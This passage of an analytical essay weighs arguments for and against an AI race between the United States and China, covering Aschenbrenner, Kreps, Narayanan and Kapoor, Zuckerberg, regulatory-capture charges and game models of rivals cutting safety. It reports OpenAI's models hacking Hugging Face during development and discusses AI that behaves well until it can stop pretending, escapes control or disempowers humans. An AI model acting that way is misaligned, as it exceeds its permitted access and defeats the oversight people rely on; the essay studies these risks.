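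The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) makes a broader case for racing. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, so the United States must win this race as it won the space race. According to the law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, the plan includes more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen American influence abroad. The plan also calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. However, a country can lose and regain a dominant market share, unlike a decisive strategic advantage, so falling behind for a year would be harmful but not irreversible.

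President Trump's statements are closer to Aschenbrenner's view. In July 2026 he said, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period" (IANS, *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI*, 2026). In September, a day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump played down the need. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he worried about giving up America's edge over China and thought that winning would itself help to address the risks. He also said that unnamed "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never come about. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details.

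Winning the race could reduce the risk of Chinese domination, but it would protect people from misaligned AI only if the winner had solved alignment or still had time to solve it. Aschenbrenner tries to explain how the winner would meet that condition, but Trump did not.

### Kreps on the danger of a long wait

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed that does not depend on winning the race. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, she argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. During that period, states know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are or what those rivals intend. Each may mistake another's precautions for preparations to attack. Similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed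 to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

Faster development would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI to make crises safer once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions might lead to war. Each would keep its own system, but they could agree on common methods for testing them, so that their forecasts would start to converge.

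Kreps's argument assumes that governments know roughly what their rivals have, through published test results, disclosures about models and estimates of computing power. She concedes that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up may lose ground to one that stays secret. She therefore proposes small steps that each side can verify, such as tracking compute and energy use. A country would find it hard to follow both Kreps and Aschenbrenner, because he wants to lock down American laboratories, which would deprive China of the information that she thinks keeps the peace.

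Racing could also make each year more dangerous. Ten years with a 1 percent annual chance of war carry a total risk of about 10 percent, as do five years with a 2 percent annual chance. Racing therefore reduces the total risk only if it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it raises the annual risk. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, expects the annual risk to rise steeply because competitors will cut corners. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, as many developers now believe, racing can shorten the wait by much less.

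### How much worse a rival's victory must be

A hypothetical example shows what the case for racing requires. Suppose the United States and an authoritarian rival are both developing superintelligence. The harm to Americans is 0 if the United States builds it first and keeps it under control, *L* if the rival does, and 100 if humanity loses control of it. Suppose also that the rival will race if the United States does.

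| What the two countries do | US first | Rival first | Control lost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50% | 20% | 30% | 30 + 0.2*L* |
| Only the rival races | 30% | 50% | 20% | 20 + 0.5*L* |
| Both hold back | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10 + 0.3*L* |

If the rival is certain to race anyway, the United States has to choose between the first two rows. Racing raises the expected harm from lost control by 10 and lowers the expected harm from a rival's victory by 0.3*L*. Racing is the better choice if *L* is greater than about 33, so someone who thinks the rival's victory would be even half as bad as losing control should favor racing.

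The answer changes if the rival would hold back when the United States did. Racing is then better only if 30 + 0.2*L* is less than 10 + 0.3*L*, which requires *L* to exceed 200, meaning the rival's victory would have to be more than twice as bad as humanity's loss of control. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of racing anyway, the threshold is 75.

Many advocates of racing might regard a permanent global dictatorship as equally bad, so that *L* is 100. They should then race if they think there is more than a one in three chance that the rival will race anyway, which makes evidence about China's intentions very important. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Aschenbrenner's essays make the dangerous world he describes more likely by treating AI as a national security contest.

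Aschenbrenner could answer that the table understates the case for racing when a country has a long lead. Suppose such a lead reduced the chance of losing control in a race from 30 to 20 percent, and the United States won in the additional cases where control was kept. Racing would then be better against a determined rival, however mild that rival's rule. Against a rival willing to hold back, racing would still be better only if *L* were above 100.

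### Keeping a lead and spending it

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a two-year lead, but Chinese developers are only some months behind, which by his reckoning leaves little or no margin for safety. He predicted that theft could erase an American lead, since the key ideas behind a model might be explained in an hour-long phone call. A less careful thief could overtake the original developer by using a stolen AI that does research to start its own intelligence explosion.

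His remedy is a government project. In *IV. The Project*, the next essay in the series, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American laboratories will have more or less voluntarily merged into a national effort. Researchers would work in secure buildings under constant monitoring, and the state would guard the data centres. Amodei's export controls offer a second defence, because a stolen model still needs chips to run on. Brundage agrees that compute would be the main limit on states that stole American models. Neither measure would stop Chinese developers from making their own discoveries.

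The government would also have to be willing to use the lead. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies might race each other through an intelligence explosion, so they would need to coordinate before any of them could slow down without falling behind. A merger would solve that problem but leave the decision to officials, and he admits he is not confident they would be competent. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which proposes such an effort, says the project should consider how well its control methods work before deciding which capabilities to develop, but must balance this with "an imperative for speed".

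Trump said in July that America was leading China "by a lot", yet in September he gave that lead as a reason not to slow down. A defender could reply that it was too early to slow down, since a pause is most valuable during an intelligence explosion and any time spent on one sooner is wasted. But the pressure to keep going would also be greatest then. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who see ambiguous signs that the next system might be misaligned, just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the current one. They must decide whether to delay training by three months, and he does not say what they would do.

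### Whether a losing rival would attack

Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", at least early on. He hopes to prevent an attack by protecting the data centres and offering the deal as soon as the outcome is clear. He reasons that the loser would prefer a guaranteed place in the new order to a desperate war.

The deal would work only if China believed that the United States would keep its promises even once it had the power to break them safely. The Soviet Union needed less trust to accept the nuclear bargain, because it kept its own arsenal. Amodei's coalition has a similar difficulty. It would be open to every country, but the Chinese Communist Party might see the conditions against repression as a demand to give up power.

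Another reply is that the threat is smaller than Aschenbrenner believes. The political scientist James Fearon, also in the RAND collection, argues that AGI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, a country losing the race has less reason to strike, but the winner also gains less by racing. The strategist Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that even a false fear of being disarmed could start a war.

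Other RAND researchers want to reduce this fear without relying on winning the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to survive whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

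### Who would control the winner

An American victory would not prevent permanent disempowerment if a president or company used superintelligence to seize power at home. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive who controlled superintelligence could overthrow the US government, which he sees as a reason to put the technology under a public chain of command. He points out that the US military could already seize power, but that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have held it in check for generations. He would add Senate confirmation for the project's leaders and bring in allied democracies as a further check.

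This reply is weakest in what it says about the generals. Aschenbrenner warns that a foreign dictator could use obedient machines to replace soldiers who might refuse an order. The same machines would remove that check on the US government. *America's Superintelligence Project* shares his sense of urgency about China but warns that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this".

Amodei addresses the problem more directly. In a January 2026 essay, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* (2026), he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In his June essay, he proposes that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee autonomous weapons, and that the law forbid using them against people at home. He would also stop the government from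 buying Americans' personal data for mass surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. He wants checks on companies too, since he does not think either they or governments can safely have full control.

Most of these protections require new laws, which would need the support of the government they are meant to restrain. Amodei thinks even the policies governments have begun to adopt are at least a year behind the technology. The faster a country races, the more likely it is to have superintelligence before the laws to govern it.

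## The case that the danger is overstated

Most of the advocates and opponents of racing described so far expect that AI could soon let someone, or the AI itself, dominate everyone else. Some critics think AI will change the world too gradually for that. Others think competition protects humanity, because many rival developers keep each other from dominating. Some suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would hurt their competitors.

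### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control.

The argument starts from the difference between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to use them. An invention changes little until people use it, and organisations adapt slowly. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric power, they gained little. The benefits took nearly 40 years to appear, because owners had to redesign their factories around production lines and retrain workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis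 did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep AI from gaining dangerous power, however capable it becomes. Companies can restrict a system's access to data and tools, monitor it, and make its actions reversible. They think market forces, helped by regulation, will push companies towards such controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They doubt that AI acting alone will be much more capable than people working with AI, because human ability depends more on tools and learning than on biology.

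A misaligned system would also have to pass many smaller tests before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because it had been told to fetch them quickly, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. In early 2025, astronomers similarly gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question.

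Narayanan and Kapoor point out that mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies all neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. They expect less of a race between countries, because a country that allows careless use of AI suffers most of the resulting accidents. States raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race to develop nuclear power. This comparison leaves out much of what worries opponents of racing, because the essay excludes military AI and a system that escaped human control would also harm countries that did not build it.

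Narayanan has since argued that a race to AGI would also be pointless. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, he said that today's models could already transform the economy once organisations adapted to them. Those gains would not depend on any further milestone, so a country would not secure them by reaching one first.

### Whether AI could accelerate its own progress

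An intelligence explosion could avoid the delays of slow adoption because it would take place inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools quickly. Narayanan accepts that his framework holds only until a break with the past of this kind. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that we should not expect an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility seriously, list his *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) among what may be the strongest arguments against it.

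Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Such growth requires each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder, for a long time. He gives several reasons to doubt this. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more effort. A single slow step can hold up the whole process, however fast the others become. Chips and energy run into physical limits. And large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller increases in performance.

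The point about slow steps has a simple mathematical form, known as Amdahl's law. If AI can do a share *f* of some work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. Making that third a hundred times faster would make the whole job only about 1.5 times faster. But if AI could make 99 percent of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job would go about 50 times faster. Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about how much of the work AI will be unable to speed up.

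Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested whether AI agents could do such research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they gave up their most ambitious goals within a day. When reviews pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats. The evidence is thin, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested only two papers, and the judges knew that AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach.

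Even a superintelligence would have to act in the physical world. Narayanan's example is medicine, where trials of a new treatment often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. James Fearon makes a similar argument about war. Rendall and colleagues report that he argues brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything. He also thinks countermeasures would keep a nuclear power from being disarmed.

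Fearon's doubts weaken both *The Manhattan Trap* and Aschenbrenner's case for racing. They do much less to rule out a coup in the winning country or an AI that gains influence without fighting a nuclear power.

### What progress in 2026 refutes

The doubts about AI's abilities now look weaker. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great creative leaps of human science. A month later, according to Quanta Magazine, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had settled a long-standing question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper written with the company's AI, Claude. The same month, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. In November Alpöge and Claude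 proved it, and the maintainers of Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Nobody can now reasonably argue that AI is safe because such abilities are far off. Narayanan could reply that computers can check a proof, and that he always expected AI to do best where success is easy to verify. But he had also called creativity the clearest example of what cannot be verified, and a long search for a checkable proof can evidently produce what mathematicians failed to find for 167 years. It is still unclear how far this applies to research without such checks.

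In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not quite refute the prediction, since people often give to charity willingly, but it makes human ability look much less like an upper limit on persuasion.

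The claim that adoption is slow has held up better. In May 2026, when Narayanan and Kapoor published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* through the Knight First Amendment Institute, American economic growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Narayanan's team also found that AI agents had become far more accurate over about two years, but their reliability (how consistently and safely they worked) had improved by only five or ten percentage points. The physical limits also remain, because proving the Riemann hypothesis does not shorten a clinical trial or build a missile.

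But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. A misaligned AI would be an attacker too, so it wouldn't have to wait either. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July during development, before any customer had adopted them, whereas the 2025 essay had placed AI's risks mainly in deployment.

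Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the same defences work against human and AI attackers. They call this approach *resilience*: finding and patching weak software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and protecting hospitals and power grids. OpenAI's response partly supports their view, since the company paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether such corrections would still work on a system able to hide its intentions.

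### Competition as protection

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants to prevent any single AI from becoming dominant. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everybody, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some over others. He would give each person AI that pursues that person's goals, so that people, companies and their AI agents keep each other in check.

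Zuckerberg argues that the most dangerous companies are those that train powerful models and keep them to themselves. He writes that a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases without deserving to, but that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. Similarly, a lone owner of superintelligence could break into almost any computer, but if everyone had it, they could use it to repair their systems.

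Narayanan and Kapoor make a more modest case for open models, which anyone can download and run. They point out that if everyone depends on the same few models, everyone is exposed to the same weaknesses, as in the 2000s, when worms spread because so many computers ran Windows. Restricting models to a few companies would also keep outside researchers from studying them closely. But they admit that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

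Zuckerberg's argument works best against a company or government that wants to dominate, and less well where attack is easier than defence. He says that there are few precedents for judging how likely AI is to help people make biological or chemical weapons, and that he would adjust the strategy if harmful cases appeared. But by then nobody could withdraw a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

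Zuckerberg thinks that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to those people's interests. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that such use shows only how AI behaves while people can still correct it. Rival AI systems might also restrain each other but leave humans with no say. Zuckerberg partly agrees, since he doubts that anyone can rely on superintelligence that people do not direct.

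Self-improving AI is the most serious difficulty for Zuckerberg's argument, and he discusses it at length. He imagines a system that learns to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It would need only about 1 percent of the world's compute to match everyone else combined. Zuckerberg concludes that Meta and its competitors must give enough compute to self-improvement to keep up with each other, while reserving most of it for people's own goals. The balance of power then lasts only as long as no competitor gets far ahead.

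Critics reply that having many competitors may also make developers rush, because each has more rivals who could build transformative AI first. Zuckerberg's essay gives them some support. He says a lab that does not let its AI use substantial compute to improve itself will fall behind, that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American models by a month could put the country's lead at risk. A developer that stopped to fix a safety problem would therefore weaken the balance between competitors that was supposed to keep everyone safe. Anthony Aguirre told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and called for a pause.

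So far no developer dominates, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones, which fits Zuckerberg's view. But power is less dispersed than this suggests. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude for its August work on the Riemann hypothesis. In June, the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which prompted Britain to study how losing access to such models would affect it. Meta itself had stopped releasing open models, and in August it promised to release "some" again. Amodei adds that even open models take a lot of compute to train and run, so whoever owns the chips keeps much of the power.

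### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks says a regulator would leave models waiting for approval while China went ahead without such constraints. Sacks considers AI "too powerful to centralize".

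In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, explains how regulatory capture might work. Independent safety tests would be expensive, and a ten-person start-up could not afford the staff to comply with complicated rules. If the government also suppressed open models, their users would have to buy access from companies such as Anthropic. Miller compares this to drug companies designing an approval process too costly for makers of generic drugs.

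Amodei answered that regulatory capture depends on what the rules contain. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many regulations it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also wants to leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks. Kahn agrees that large companies usually find rules easier to follow, but notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

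Exemptions address Miller's point about start-ups better than his point about open models. If the government blocked the release of a large open model, a small company that builds its product on that model would suffer even if the company were exempt, and Anthropic would gain a customer. The critics have interests too. Zuckerberg wants the United States to loosen restrictions on training data and let developers train models on other models' outputs, which would help Meta.

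A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. AI progress in 2026 makes it hard to dismiss the warnings about AI's abilities as marketing, and even Zuckerberg, who complains of "doom" in the industry, expects superintelligence within a few years. None of this confirms that such AI would be misaligned or would take control. But people with no AI to sell give the same warning, and a motive of regulatory capture cannot explain theirs. MIRI, for example, proposes a treaty that would stop all work on more capable models, including Anthropic's.

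## Game models in which rivals cut safety

The case against racing depends on the claim that competitors give up safety for speed. Economists and other researchers have studied this trade-off with small mathematical games, in which each player weighs a better chance of winning against a greater chance of disaster. The games assume that being safer means being slower, so they can't be used to test that assumption. Researchers can use them to work out how much safety rivals would give up if it is true, and whether rivals would be more careful if there were fewer of them, if they knew more about each other, or if the catastrophe were worse.

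### A leader with a rival close behind

Much of the later work refers to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which covers its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the precautions the other teams took.

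Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*, which gives it a payoff of just under *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

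*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *D*/*e*.

If the leader chose a safety level above *D*/*e*, it would tempt the second team to overtake it, and if it chose a lower level, it would run an unnecessary risk. It therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The second team could win only by giving up all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. The second team could then win with a safety level just under 0.2, but its expected payoff from letting the leader win is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Both results match Armstrong and colleagues' rule.

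The most capable team wins in both cases, as it would have if every team had chosen complete safety. The leader gives up safety only to discourage a rival.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same rule to study a pledge by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge reduces enmity because losing is less bad when the winner keeps less. Suppose enmity is 1 and companies pledge two thirds of the prize to causes that they value half as much as their own profits. Their effective enmity halves under the paper's formula, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. The pledge's main weakness is enforcement, because a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to break its promise.

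### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum equally likely. The values in the table come from their formulas with the maximum set to 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
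| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row. If capabilities are public, this is because the leader usually has a smaller lead. The average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

If nobody knows any team's capability, more teams are dangerous for another reason, which is that each has less to lose by cutting safety. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *x* becomes more likely to win by *x*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *s* is its safety level and *e* is enmity. The cut also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is half of all cases when there are two teams. If both teams start from complete safety and enmity is 0.5, the gain and the loss are each 0.5*x*, so neither team has a reason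 to cut. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the loss falls to 0.2*x* while the gain stays at 0.5*x*, and each team benefits from cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety, and so does a leader that can see a rival just behind. But more information sometimes helps. With an enmity of 0.5, the teams in the table are safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

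This result casts some doubt on Sarah Kreps's proposal that states should disclose more about their AI, although she was worried about war and the model is about accidents. AI companies also publish test results for their systems, so each has a fairly good idea of how close its rivals are.

Adding teams can also lower the risk. If capabilities range up to 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams skip precautions in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. These risks are much lower than those in the table because capability now affects who wins far more than skipping precautions does.

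These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that each unit of safety costs one unit of speed, that all teams feel the same enmity, and that each team chooses its level of safety only once. Teams therefore cannot reward each other for restraint over time, as they can in models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could include uncertain capabilities and a race that unfolds gradually. They add that teams that trusted each other might agree to be safer than the model predicts.

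### A race in many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that react to each other and copy successful strategies. Two developers race to complete a fixed number of development steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize. They also earn a smaller income at each step from the products they already have. At every step, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and works *v* times as fast. A developer that always skips them has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. One that skips them half the time runs half that risk. If an unsafe step is discovered, the developer earns nothing from its products at that step.

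Han and colleagues calculated how common three strategies would become in a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever earns more. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than any income along the way, so the table leaves that income out. It shows a developer's average winnings per step if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the probability of disaster is 60 percent. The unit is the prize divided by the number of steps.

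| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer plays safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer plays unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe developers finish together and share the prize, earning 0.5 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but keeps it only 40 percent of the time, so it earns 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 on average. Two unsafe developers split that average and earn 0.3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers choose to be unsafe even though both would earn more if they were safe.

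At other risks, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > *v*(1 − *p*), which means that *p* must exceed 1 − 1/*v*. With unsafe work 1.5 times as fast, that is 33 percent. But safe play doesn't spread as soon as the risk passes this level. Consider a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. It earns more on average by playing safe only if

0.5 + 0 > *v*(1 − *p*) + 0.5*v*(1 − *p*),

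which means that *p* must exceed 1 − 1/(3*v*), or about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would all be better off playing safe, but unsafe play takes over. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed in this range. Below 33 percent, they think it would do harm, because everyone gains from finishing sooner.

Unsafe play can also persist in some stag hunts. If the risk is 70 percent, an unsafe developer earns only 0.45 against a safe rival, less than the 0.5 it would get by playing safe too. But a safe developer that meets an unsafe rival gets nothing, so playing safe is the bigger gamble. The conditional strategy does not solve this problem in a short race, because a developer that starts safe falls behind at the first step, and skipping precautions after that only lets it keep pace with a rival that is already ahead.

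In a long race, the income at each step matters more than a distant prize, and both safe strategies do much better. The chance that unsafe play is discovered also matters more than the speed it gains. If disasters are unlikely, developers may even be too careful, because safe play can spread although everyone would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues therefore want regulators to find out whether a race will be short or long before acting. Adding more developers to a short race widens the range in which regulation is needed, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

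In the main version of the model, a disaster harms only the developer that skipped precautions. This might describe a company that loses its customers after a serious accident, but losing control of AI would harm everyone. Han and colleagues report that their results for short races stay the same if the participants share the damage. One reason is that a safe developer that is losing such a race has almost nothing left to lose. But the model counts only winnings from the race. People who lost control of their future would lose much more than that, so the range from 33 to 78 percent cannot be applied to permanent disempowerment.

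The model also assumes that any developer may race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same race on networks in which each developer competes only with its neighbours. On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, unsafe play was about as common as in the original model, and giving each developer eight neighbours changed little. Unsafe play was much rarer on networks in which a few developers had many connections and most had few, and rarer still when a developer's neighbours were also likely to be connected to each other.

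Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected developers. This conclusion is more relevant to the thousands of companies that build AI products than to the race for transformative AI. Only a handful of companies are near the front of that race, and they all compete with each other, as in the original model.

### A catastrophe that everyone shares

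In the two-country game described earlier, raising the chance of disaster turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each rival does best to be careful if the other is. The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues gave a similar result. However, Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe no longer matters.

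Tan's model has two countries, either of which can deploy AGI first at a cost of *I*. With probability *q* the AGI is aligned, and the country that deployed it gains *V*. Otherwise it ruins both countries, at a cost of *C* to each. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

- for the country that goes first, *qV* − (1 − *q*)*C* − *I*
- for the other country, −(1 − *q*)*C*

A country decides whether to go first by comparing the two payoffs. The loss from ruin appears in both and cancels out, so the advantage of going first is *qV* − *I*.

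Suppose the prize adds 100 to a country's payoff, deploying AGI subtracts 10, and the AGI has a 60 percent chance of being aligned. If it is misaligned, the resulting ruin subtracts 200 from each country's payoff. The country that deploys first then has an expected payoff of −30, and the other has −80. If ruin subtracts 2,000 instead, the expected payoffs are −750 and −800. Deploying first is better by 50 in both cases, although both countries would be better off if nobody deployed AGI.

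Tan calls the range of prizes for which countries race against their own interest the *suicide region*. With ruin at 200, it runs from about 17, where going first becomes better than going second, to 150, where deployment becomes worthwhile in its own right. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region, which extends to 1,350 with ruin at 2,000.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. With AGI, a country is still exposed to its rival's system even if it doesn't deploy its own.

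The cancellation depends on assuming that if one country waits, the other will deploy equally dangerous AGI. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *r*, and that both countries get 0 if neither does. With ruin at 200, waiting is worth −80*r* and going first is worth −30, so a country should go first only if *r* is above 37.5 percent. With ruin at 2,000, *r* must be above about 94 percent. A larger catastrophe now makes the case for restraint much stronger. Tan partly accepts this, writing that a country with reliable evidence that its rival was nowhere near deployment would go back to weighing the cost of ruin.

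This also affects Tan's prediction about *warning shots*, limited AI disasters that some people hope would frighten governments into cooperating. He expects them not to do so unless they lead to new rules that change the payoffs, because a higher estimate of *C* still cancels out. But if each government thought the disaster might have frightened its rival too, *r* would fall, and both could have a reason to wait.

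If a country believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the loss from ruin no longer cancels out, and it makes racing more attractive. Suppose the country thinks its AGI has a 60 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. Going first is then worth an extra 0.1 × 200 = 20 if ruin is a loss of 200, and an extra 200 if ruin is a loss of 2,000. Tan calls this the saviour premium and thinks it helps to explain why people who warn about AI, such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, also run companies that build it. By the same reasoning, a country that trusted its rival's precautions more than its own would have a reason to let the rival go first.

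Tan suggests changing the payoffs by sharing the prize. In the example with ruin at 200, the suicide region would disappear if the loser were guaranteed about 47 percent of the gains. Another possibility is to require a deposit from whoever deploys AGI, which they would forfeit if independent experts had not certified the system as safe. To make a country act in both countries' interest, the deposit would have to be twice what each would lose from ruin. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this if the ruin were global, but a smaller deposit would still deter some unsafe deployment.

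Tan sees the acceleration of AI development in the United States and China in 2024 and 2025 as consistent with his model. But governments would also accelerate if they thought the danger was small, so the acceleration is weak evidence that they are in a suicide region. The model also assumes that AGI gives its first owner nearly everything, which James Fearon and others doubt. Alignment becomes more likely with time in the model, but Tan compares going first with going second at a single moment, which leaves out the safety that both countries would gain by waiting together.

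### How many competitors

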